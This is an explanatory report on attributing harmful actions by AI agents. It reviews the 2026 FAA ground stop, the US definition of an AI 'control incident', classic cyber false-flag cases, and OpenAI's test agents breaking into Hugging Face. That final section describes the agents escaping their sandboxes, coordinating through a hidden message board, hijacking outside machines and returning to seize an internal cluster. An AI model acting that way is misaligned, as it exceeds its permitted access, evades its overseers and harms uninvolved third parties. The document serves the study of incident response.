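# Attributing harmful AI actions: autonomous system, rogue operator or sponsoring state?

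## What does it mean to attribute a harmful AI action?

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harmful event, and who answers for it. Governments have long had to do this for bombings and computer intrusions, and now they must do it for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. When an agent does serious damage, a government has to decide whether the agent acted without instruction, criminals ran it, or a rival state was behind it. Misattribution, or naming the wrong cause or responsible party, could let an attacker go free or bring retaliation on an innocent country. Attribution also assumes that someone or something acted, and in November 2026 the United States was unsure for some time whether that was the case.

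### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, says in its question-and-answer page *Nationwide Ground Stop* that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. Radar data and radio contact with aircraft became unreliable in 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA then halted departures nationwide. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that the halt lasted from roughly 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. and that more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. Controllers never lost radar or radio completely, and medical and law-enforcement flights continued. By the FAA's count, airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of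 them because of the stop.

The FAA gave the order before it knew the cause. That was reasonable, since aircraft that controllers cannot reliably see should stay on the ground whether the cause is a hacker, a program or a cable. A response that makes sense whoever turns out to be responsible is a no-regret measure, though it can still be expensive, as the cancellations show.

The FAA at first announced only that several centres had communication issues and that its technicians were investigating. During the stop, Altman and Rogoway (2026) wrote in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* that it was unclear whether the cause was an internal glitch or an external action. At 4:53 p.m. they cited a CNN report in which two law-enforcement officials said that preliminary reports pointed away from a cyberattack, but warned that this could change. Officials worried enough about an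 attack to brief the director of the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Nigerian Tribune's *FBI feared cyber-attacks as US govt explains cause of hours-long travel chaos*. Ma (2026) reported in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* that the White House Situation Room also went into action. Some people also suspected a link with a Microsoft outage the day before.

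AI came under suspicion too. The FAA had recently begun to roll out SMART, an AI tool that helps plan air traffic. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection the same day. When reporters asked the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, about SMART that evening, he said there was "no possible way" it had played a part, because it only gives controllers recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to follow aircraft.

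Duffy could exclude SMART because of how the network was built. Officials had much less evidence for ruling out a cyberattack. Nobody had found signs of one, but a careful intruder may leave few, and the officials' wording reflected this. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said there was "no indication, as of yet, that this was a nefarious act against us", according to CBS News' *FAA ground stop halts flights at DFW and Dallas Love Field airports*. Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) reports that he denied a cyberattack but added that "we're still working through that process". The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, went further and said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to The Tribune's *Don't believe so*. Yet Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack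 may have*, noted that on 15 November Duffy still said "we're open", although by then he blamed the installation or the router, and that the FBI was assisting the inquiry.

The best early evidence came from the repair. When L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, blocked two remote sites, in El Dorado, Arkansas, and Amarillo, Texas, the network became stable. This tied the fault to particular equipment but did not yet explain why the equipment had failed.

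Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, eighteen days after the stop, based on a preliminary root-cause analysis (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). An L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install a new device at El Dorado on 21 October. He came back on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly, and eventually forced the installation through. The resulting configuration set off a flood of signalling over a backup copper line, which spread until older equipment elsewhere was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

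L3Harris had put out its own account the evening before. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse, and asked the manufacturer for a software change. The company and the regulator agree about the flood but not about fault. L3Harris blames the equipment, and Bedford blames the way an L3Harris employee installed it. Even though there was no attacker, nobody was hiding evidence and the equipment was on American soil, the FAA took more than two weeks to reach a preliminary finding, which left open who was responsible. Similarly, in January 2023, an outage in the FAA's system for warning pilots of hazards raised fears of a cyberattack, but the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files by mistake.

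### The questions inside "who did it?"

Even when investigators have found an act and an AI agent that carried it out, "Who did it?" combines at least four questions, and the evidence for each tends to be in a different place.

Attributing a harmful AI action can mean identifying which computers sent the commands and which model the agent used. If the agent used a model through a company's online service, the company may hold developer logs, which are stored records of accounts, prompts, model outputs and tool use. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, whether or not it runs the agent. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its files and run it on their own computers, so the developer has no usage records to hand over.

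Another question is which operator started the agent and gave it its task. Identifying the machine it ran on does not answer this, because people rent computers, steal them and log in with other people's passwords. Someone may also plant evidence so that investigators blame another party, which is called a false flag. Renting a server in that party's country can be part of one.

The sponsor is a state that directs, funds or knowingly shelters the operator. Investigators can identify an operator without knowing whether a state sponsored them. To establish sponsorship, they need evidence of orders, money or protection, which police may never find by investigating only the break-in.

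Whether anyone intended the harm is another separate question. By Bedford's account, the technician in the El Dorado case forced the installation through on purpose, but nobody has suggested that he meant to ground the country's aircraft. So investigators have to ask both whether the act was intended and whether its result was. When an AI agent is involved, the operator may have chosen only the goal and left the steps to the agent. The operator may then have caused both the act and the result without intending either.

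### Three answers and the cases between them

Most discussion of a harmful AI act considers three explanations. The first is an uninstructed action, a significant act that neither the operator nor an intruder told the agent to perform. One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The second is that a criminal or some other rogue operator set the agent to do harm. The third is that a state did it, either through its own services or through a proxy, a non-state group that acts for a state while the state denies involvement. These explanations call for very different responses. An uninstructed action is first of all a problem for the developer and whoever can shut the agent down, a criminal operator is a problem for the police, and an attack by a state may be handled by diplomats or the military.

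The list of autonomous system, rogue operator and sponsoring state mixes two scales, and an event has a place on both. One is autonomy ("the AI acted by itself") and the other is political involvement ("a state did it").

| | No state has a part | A state shelters the operator | A state runs or directs the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person directs each step** | A thief uses a model to write fraudulent e-mails | A gang does so, and its government leaves it alone | Intelligence officers use a model to write fraudulent e-mails |
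| **The agent carries out its operator's task unaided** | A gang sets an agent to break into banks | A sheltered gang sets an agent to break into foreign banks | An intelligence service sets an agent to copy a ministry's files |
| **The agent acts without instruction** | A company's test agent breaks into an outside firm | A sheltered gang's agent disables a hospital that the gang never named | An intelligence service's agent disables the network it had orders only to watch |

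Every cell describes something that could happen, so evidence about one scale does not settle the position on the other. If investigators show that an agent chose nearly all of its own steps, they have learned little about who started it. Proof that a government owned the server does not show whether any official wanted the damage. The two scales may still be correlated in practice, perhaps because well-funded services will run agents with more autonomy than petty thieves do, or will supervise them more closely, but investigators would have to establish this case by case. The ground stop has no cell because no agent took part.

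The bottom right cell is the awkward case for diplomacy. Imagine that an intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy files from a foreign port, and the agent shuts down the cranes while doing so. The service can truthfully say that nobody ordered the shutdown, but the port's government can correctly reply that the service put the agent there. The law of state responsibility has its own tests for whether the sending state is legally answerable.

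A hijacked agent creates the opposite problem. An outsider has redirected its behaviour, for example through stolen access or through text planted where the agent will read it (prompt injection). The machine, the account and the logs may all lead to an operator who did nothing wrong, or who was at most careless about security. The outsider could be a criminal or a state, so calling the agent "hijacked" puts the event in a different category but doesn't establish which one.

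A state may also tolerate a group without directing it, knowing that the group attacks foreigners from its territory and choosing to do nothing. Such a state counts as a sponsor in the sense used here because it knowingly shelters an operator, but the group is a proxy only if it acts on the state's behalf. The distinction depends on what officials knew and wanted, which outsiders can seldom observe directly.

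When a developer is negligent, the agent causes the harm and the developer answers for it. Nobody told the agent to do harm, but somebody left a test machine connected to the internet, or gave the agent more access than the task needed. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, 16 October 2026), the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, advise developers to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices are voluntary, but a developer whose agent escapes through a known gap will now find it harder to claim to be surprised.

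### What US agencies mean by a "control incident"

The same ten practices contain the US government's definition of an AI acting on its own. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the "SI" in them stands for "super intelligence", because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". It does not mean that the systems surpass human beings.

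In the agencies' definition, an "SI control incident" has these elements:

- One or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions".
- Those actions compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed.
- The operator imposed them to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A control incident can occur in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anybody outside the organisation. The agencies call an event a "near-miss" if it did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

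NIST and its partners compare control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, with the older legal notion of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to, but a control incident need not involve computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation and one that makes unauthorised payments.

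The definition leaves a good deal out, partly by design. If an operator orders an agent to attack a hospital, the attack is not a control incident, however much of it the agent carries out unaided, because the agent was instructed. The agencies also treat an act as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in the model. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary in National Law Review, reduces the question to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. That distinction makes sense for engineers, who would fix a disobedient agent and a hijacked one in different ways. But the damage to the attacked organisation is the same, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised the guidance for leaving victims exposed. Some of the gap may close later, as NIST is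 considering a second part to its general incident guidance, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The definition of a control incident also leaves out some uninstructed acts, because it requires the agent to compromise limits that its operator imposed. Suppose a criminal gives an agent a broad aim and no limits, and the agent attacks something the criminal never had in mind. The attack is uninstructed in the ordinary sense, but on a literal reading it is hard to call it a control incident, because the agent had no limits to compromise. Counting the criminal's wish not to attract the police as an "implicit" policy would stretch a phrase that the agencies wrote for companies training and testing their own systems.

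Applying the definition also requires knowing what the operator told the agent to do and what the operator forbade. A company investigating its own test has this information, but a foreign government investigating a disabled power station must first find the operator, rule out an intruder, and obtain the instructions or good evidence of them.

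## How do states work out who carried out a cyberattack, and how have they gone wrong?

Governments had decades of practice in tracing hackers before AI agents arrived. Intruders route their commands through other people's machines, often in several countries, so a government that wants to respond must decide how far to trust the trail. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on interviews with investigators and on security companies' published reports. It argues that investigators reduce uncertainty by degrees, rather than either solving a technical puzzle or failing to, and that their progress depends on the time and skill a government devotes to the case. That in turn usually depends on how much damage the attack did.

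### Technical, operational and strategic questions

At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in, what the malicious code does and which machines it contacted. They can often answer these questions from logs and files. At the operational level, analysts ask what kind of operation it was, for example how much preparation it needed and whether it belongs to a longer campaign. They usually have several competing explanations at this stage. At the strategic level, the questions are who is responsible, why they did it and how the victim should respond.

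Certainty tends to fall as the questions become more political. Forensic traces can show how an intruder entered, but they seldom reveal a motive, and collecting more of them doesn't help much. A wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call "aperture", helps more. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, intruders had copied files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, and the evidence at first overwhelmed the FBI. Military intelligence officers joined the inquiry in 1999. They added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Only then could US investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call "a reasonable level of certainty". Companies rarely have such sources, so Rid and Buchanan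 think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with much confidence.

A spy's tip or a political crisis, rather than a technical question, may prompt investigators to look for an intrusion, and it will also affect what they expect to find. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example based on Shamoon, the 2012 attack that disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. If Saudi investigators discovered that the attackers were Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia, they might be tempted to assume that Iran had given the orders, even without evidence connecting the activists to Tehran. Rid and Buchanan propose that senior officials question the analysis and, if the stakes are high enough, that a separate team repeat it.

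Intelligence agencies use graded language to express how likely their answers are. British agencies, for example, use "almost certain" for a probability of about 95% or more. Analysts also state their confidence in an estimate, based on the quality of its sources and reasoning. They might judge something "likely" with low confidence if their only support is one untested source. How sure a government needs to be before acting depends on the action. It might reasonably block a server because an attack probably came through it, but want far better evidence before expelling diplomats.

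### What the evidence is worth, and how easily intruders forge it

Intruders often reuse servers and accounts across operations to save money and effort. They may hijack a stranger's computer, rent a server or own one. Rented servers are often the most useful to investigators, because the provider may have registration details and logs. A server's location is very weak evidence of who was responsible, since it may be part of a false flag. A link to particular servers that a known group has used before is stronger evidence, since a forger would have to identify those servers and get access to them.

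Code can be stronger evidence if few people have it. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also wrote the spying tool Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not in circulation. Code that many intruders share can't identify any one of them, and even rare code may only identify a supplier that equips several hacking groups. A forger can easily copy fragments of malware that security companies have published, but would have to steal source code that its owner has kept private.

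Analysts also look at working habits, such as the order in which an intruder tries things, the tools they prefer and the commands they keep mistyping. These habits are hard to fake because an imitator must keep them up throughout a long operation. Intruders also make mistakes that reveal who they are. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing his real e-mail address.

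Language and working hours are much easier to fake. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, and the indictment showed that their servers were idle at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying tool called Careto and thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use it. But an intruder can hire a Spanish speaker or change a computer's clock, so Rid and Buchanan consider this kind of evidence useful mainly for backing up a hypothesis that other evidence supports.

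Sometimes investigators can identify a person and then work out who employs them. In June 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. He then found a photo album with a folder called "office", and details in the pictures led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Fabricating a life in that much detail would take years. Still, CrowdStrike's competitors FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical about this kind of research.

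Investigators can narrow the list of suspects by considering capability and motive. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably needed centrifuges of the same model for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes working out which states have both the capacity and the incentive to use hackers as proxies before looking at the details of an attack. This is meant to reduce false accusations, which can feed hostility between governments. But the approach depends on knowing what each government wants, and an attacker can choose a target that makes someone else look guilty.

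Secret intelligence is the hardest evidence for an intruder to forge, because they don't know which phones are tapped or which colleagues are informers. Intercepted orders may also be the only direct evidence of a sponsor. But a government that publishes such intelligence may lose the source, so the public and the accused state often never see the evidence that best convinces a cabinet.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

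In early February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, the US Air Force noticed intruders in military computers. The intruders had entered logistics and accounting systems that the Pentagon needed to move its troops. Investigators traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). John Hamre, the Deputy Defense Secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. Michael Vatis, who led the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, later told the Senate that the timing and the Gulf providers "caused many to believe that Iraq was behind the intrusions" (Vatis (1999), in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999*).

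Hamre said afterwards that his department had concluded after about a week that it was "probably hackers", though the overseas element left some doubt (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). That doubt lasted until at least 18 February, when an FBI memo to all field offices about press interest in the case, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), still described the scale and timing of the intrusions as a major concern for the Pentagon.

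The culprits were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older Israeli teenager. Freeh (1998), the FBI's director, described the investigation in a report to the Attorney General. The Air Force alerted the FBI on 3 February. A court authorised investigators to intercept the intruders' data, which they used to obtain a search warrant. On 25 February, agents searched both homes, and the boys confessed in front of their parents and gave information about the Israeli. US agents flew to Israel on 14 March, and the Israeli teenager was under arrest by 18 March.

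Nobody had planted evidence against Iraq. The traffic really had passed through the Emirates, but anybody could have sent it that way. The intruders' method didn't help identify them either, because they used a weakness that had been widely known for about a year. The main reason to suspect Iraq was that it had a motive at that moment. The wiretap and the confessions settled the case because they tied the intrusions to particular people, and investigators could get this evidence because two of those people lived within reach of an American court.

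### TV5Monde, 2015

On the evening of 8 April 2015, all twelve channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde went off the air. Messages from a "Cyber Caliphate" appeared on its Twitter and Facebook pages, claiming allegiance to Islamic State and threatening France. Gunmen had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier, so another jihadist attack seemed plausible.

Accounts differ on how well the disguise worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* calls it a false flag that convinced French authorities they were dealing with terrorism. But Yves Bigot, the broadcaster's director-general, remembers France's cyber agency advising him early on to say only that the messages claimed to come from Islamic State (BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*). Perhaps the public and some officials believed the claim while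 the technical investigators kept an open mind. The investigators had good reason to be cautious, since anyone who controls a victim's Twitter account can claim to be from any group.

Investigators found a more elaborate operation than the messages suggested. The intruders had first entered the network on 23 January and studied how the station broadcast its signal. They then wrote software specifically to destroy the broadcasting equipment. They used seven points of entry, among them a Dutch company that supplied the studios' remote-controlled cameras.

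Two months after the attack, FireEye published its evidence. The Cyber Caliphate's website was in the same block of internet addresses as machines belonging to APT28, a hacking group that FireEye believed the Russian government sponsored, and the site used a server and registrar that the group had used before (BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV Channel*). The Moscow Times (2015) cited a judicial source who said the Islamist theory was no longer the main lead. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Paris prosecutor's office had confirmed it was "focusing on the Russian angle" and that Russia denied involvement. Shared hosting alone would not prove much, since someone could have rented space near APT28's machines to frame it, but Bigot later said that the investigation had established a link to the group.

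Investigators told Yves Bigot, the head of the French broadcaster TV5Monde, that they had proved the attack on the station was meant to destroy it and was linked to APT28. He doubted that they would ever find out why the hackers had chosen TV5Monde, or who had given them "the order and the money". British officials thought the attack was probably a test of cyber weapons.

France did not publicly name the sponsor for another ten years. On 29 April 2025 the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) listed the TV5Monde sabotage among operations for which the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had used APT28. The ministry gave no evidence for the 2015 case. ANSSI, France's cyber agency, issued a technical report the same day, *Targeting and compromise of French entities using the APT28 intrusion set* (2025),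 which covered activity since 2021. So the public can check part of the case against APT28 but has to take the French government's word that the GRU was behind the TV5Monde attack.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

Whoever attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, hid false evidence where only specialists would find it. During the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, a program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' website and wireless network, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Security companies compared the program with malware they had collected and found that it resembled the tools of several groups, including Lazarus, which the United States links to North Korea.

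Kaspersky found what looked like the best evidence linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools add a small block of data called the Rich header to the files they produce, recording which versions of the tools were used. One Olympic Destroyer file had the same Rich header as an older Lazarus program, and Kaspersky knew of no other files with that header. But when its researchers compared the header with the rest of the file, they found that it described older tools than the ones that had built the program, showing that someone had copied it from a Lazarus file.

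Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, less than four weeks after the attack. It removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. The *Washington Post* had already reported on 24 February that unnamed US intelligence officials blamed the GRU. The official accusation came on 19 October 2020, about thirty-two months after the ceremony, when the US Justice Department announced charges against six GRU officers for this and other attacks. An indictment is only an accusation, and Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a court may never hear the evidence.

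Researchers caught this forgery because the forger carelessly copied a header that did not match the tools used to build the program. They know only about the false flags that failed, so nobody can say how many have succeeded.

### Turla and the Iranian servers, 2019

Careful analysts may be able to spot planted clues that imitate another group's work, but Turla, a hacking group that the United States has linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, used another group's real tools and servers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published warnings in November 2017 and January 2018 about two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, which it connected with Turla. In October 2019, the centre and the NSA announced that the tools were very likely Iranian in origin. Turla had acquired them and used them against its own targets.

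Turla had also broken into the systems an Iranian group used to control its victims' computers, and had used them to install its own software. A victim who traced the intrusion back would have reached a server run by Iranian hackers. The victim could have proved that the server, the tools and the access were Iranian and still been wrong about who was stealing the files. The British and American agencies judged that the Iranians almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

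The order of events was an important part of the evidence. On some machines, an address associated with the Iranian group had installed a tool, and Turla's servers had later connected to it. Analysts therefore needed records from several victims and knowledge of both groups, which few organisations have. In June 2019, Symantec, an American security company, had independently reported a similar takeover in a Middle Eastern government's network and traced it back to January 2018. Turla may have wanted access to the Iranians' victims more than a disguise, but the takeover could still have misled an investigator.

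### Private findings and public accusations

Once a government has privately decided who attacked it, it must decide whether to accuse them publicly. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Florian Egloff and Max Smeets (2021) treat this as a separate decision, in which the quality of the intelligence is only one consideration. Officials must also weigh how serious the incident was, how an accusation would affect relations with the accused state and with allies, and what they can do afterwards. A government may be sure who attacked it and still keep quiet, perhaps to protect an informer or to keep watching the intruders. Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution is not always better.

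Officials may not have settled who decides whether to attribute an attack. In an exercise that the research institute ISIS Malaysia ran for Malaysian agencies and businesses, participants tried to investigate simulated attacks but were unsure what to do with the results (ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector*). Some asked whether their findings should go to the Attorney General's Chambers before anyone attributed the attack. The organisers noted that agencies usually take days or weeks to coordinate, while the attacks in the exercise could spread within hours.

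Governments that do go public choose how much to reveal. In October 2012 the US Defense Secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Shamoon attack in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without saying Iran was responsible. The press took this as an accusation, but he had given no evidence for anyone to examine. The 2014 indictment of the five Chinese officers named them, identified their victims and described what they had taken. It still contained fewer forensic details than the security company Mandiant's report on the same army unit, published fifteen months earlier. Rid and Buchanan argue for more openness, partly because outsiders can then find errors and add evidence, as several companies did when they analysed Stuxnet.

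Exposure can disrupt an operation. The unit in Mandiant's report stopped the activity described there for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after publication. The operators of Careto dismantled their network within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Other groups disappeared after reports that named no suspect or country, so they may have been reacting more to losing their tools and servers than to being blamed. Some groups carried on, such as NetTraveler, which moved its control servers to Hong Kong.

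There is less evidence that naming a state changes its policy. Western governments named the GRU repeatedly from 2018 onwards, and the European Union imposed sanctions. Yet in 2025 France accused the GRU of using APT28 against about a dozen French organisations since 2021. France may have had other reasons for the accusation, such as supporting its allies or justifying further measures. The GRU might also have done more without the accusations, but nobody can observe that.

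### What AI agents change

Much of this work assumes a human attacker. Analysts link two intrusions by finding the same human choices in both, and an AI agent that decides its own steps may leave fewer of them to compare. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, expects two unrelated attackers to look alike if they use the same agent against similar networks (Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*). He also thinks one attacker could look different from victim to victim, and that an operator could tell an agent to imitate a rival group's tools and timing. These are a vendor's predictions, not measurements. But the forger of Olympic Destroyer failed because of one inconsistent detail, and an agent could keep many details consistent with little effort. Kasabji expects analysts to rely more on what the human still decides, such as the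 target, the information sought and how much risk to accept.

Investigators have also relied on the scarcity of skill. In the Stuxnet case, they could exclude most suspects because so few organisations had the expertise. If a criminal can get much of that expertise by running a capable agent, a sophisticated intrusion will be weaker evidence of who was behind it. Some requirements will remain scarce, such as a stock of Iranian centrifuges to practise on or secret knowledge of a particular plant. Analysts would then have to work out which parts of an attack needed something an agent could not supply.

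Motive was already an unreliable guide to who carried out an attack. Iraq seemed to have a good motive for the 1998 intrusions but had nothing to do with them, and nobody could explain with any confidence why the GRU would want to destroy a French television station. But in both cases a person had chosen the target, so investigators could look for a reason. An agent acting without instruction may attack an organisation that its operator had no interest in, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An analyst who starts by asking who stood to gain could draw up a plausible list of suspects that leaves out OpenAI.

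## How were the 2026 intrusions by AI companies' own agents traced?

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and at first OpenAI did not suspect them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming anyone, and the next day OpenAI contacted it, as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The two companies did not realise until 20 July that OpenAI's agents had done it. Both have since published detailed accounts, which can be compared to see what each could work out alone.

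### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes users' uploads, then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal clusters (groups of linked computers). The company attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". It had a log of more than 17,000 actions, which the intruder had launched from many short-lived computers, and the software running the agents looked like a tool for security research. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

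Much of that log seems to have come from outside Hugging Face's own network. According to the company's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent had taken over a sandbox, an isolated computer for running untrusted code, at another provider and was using it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face obtained some of the agent's logs from there, matched them with its own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The earliest were preparations, since Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July.

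Hugging Face used AI models to get through such a long log quickly. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers, and by its own estimate did in hours what would usually take days. A victim without the computers to run such a model would have been slower.

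Even with this log, Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents used or who had started them. The models belonged to the company running them, which had weakened their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face considered two other explanations, a company's online model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model. Both assumed a hostile operator looking for a model to attack with, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* likewise referred to "the attackers" and their unknown model.

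After OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the agent was so sophisticated that his company had suspected a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. The disclosure of 16 July did not mention this. There seems to be no record of anyone publicly blaming another company or a government in the five days between the disclosure and the admission. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before the admission, treated the breach mainly as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

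Tracing the connections back would have led first to bystanders. The agents' outside base was a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet without a login. The agents also stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". An investigator who stopped at either would have repeated the mistake American officials made in 1998, when the use of an internet provider in the Emirates led them to suspect Iraq.

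But Hugging Face had some evidence pointing to an AI developer. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can attack software. The recovered logs also included answers that the agent had submitted to an evaluation, and Hugging Face had found the network name of an OpenAI server. None of this was conclusive at the time. The paper describing ExploitGym and some of its code were public, so anyone could have run the test or wanted its answers. An outsider might also have broken into OpenAI's server and worked from there. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's responsibility only in the week of the admission.

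### What only OpenAI could see

OpenAI knew what the agents were supposed to be doing. In ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with dangerous hacking, and relied on sandboxes without direct internet access to contain them. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had found an unknown weakness in an internal service that supplies software packages. They used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and tried to obtain it.

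OpenAI had also seen earlier signs of trouble. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the package service in May, although they were supposed to work separately. Late that month an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity knocked the service out on 4 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the leaders handling the repair did not realise that agents were cooperating through the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had "missed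 and failed to act on several warning signs".

OpenAI held records that could have identified the intruder as soon as Hugging Face announced the break-in, but for four days nobody made the connection. Developer logs help with attribution only if someone has a reason to search them. OpenAI got one on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. The agents had returned to OpenAI's systems after 13 July and were taking control of a cluster there. OpenAI did not yet connect this activity with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there might have been no alert and perhaps no reason to look.

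On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had saved from the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in, and that its investigators had come across both the Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

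The credentials alone would have been weak evidence if they had leaked publicly, because another thief could have found the same ones. Agents had in fact collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset. OpenAI therefore treats the credential match as a sign that the two companies may have been investigating the same incident, and the account and the server name as further support. Hugging Face's disclosure had included none of these details, so each company was checking the other's evidence against its own findings. To fake this, a forger would have needed to plant matching traces in both companies' records.

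Accounts give both 19 and 20 July as the date OpenAI found out. It discovered on 19 July that something was wrong in its own network, and on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Accounts also differ on when it first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives 16 July. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July, which is probably more reliable because the report separates the disclosure from the reply to it.

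| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face and move through its systems | Apparently no one |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | Apparently no one, though Hugging Face suspects a frontier lab |
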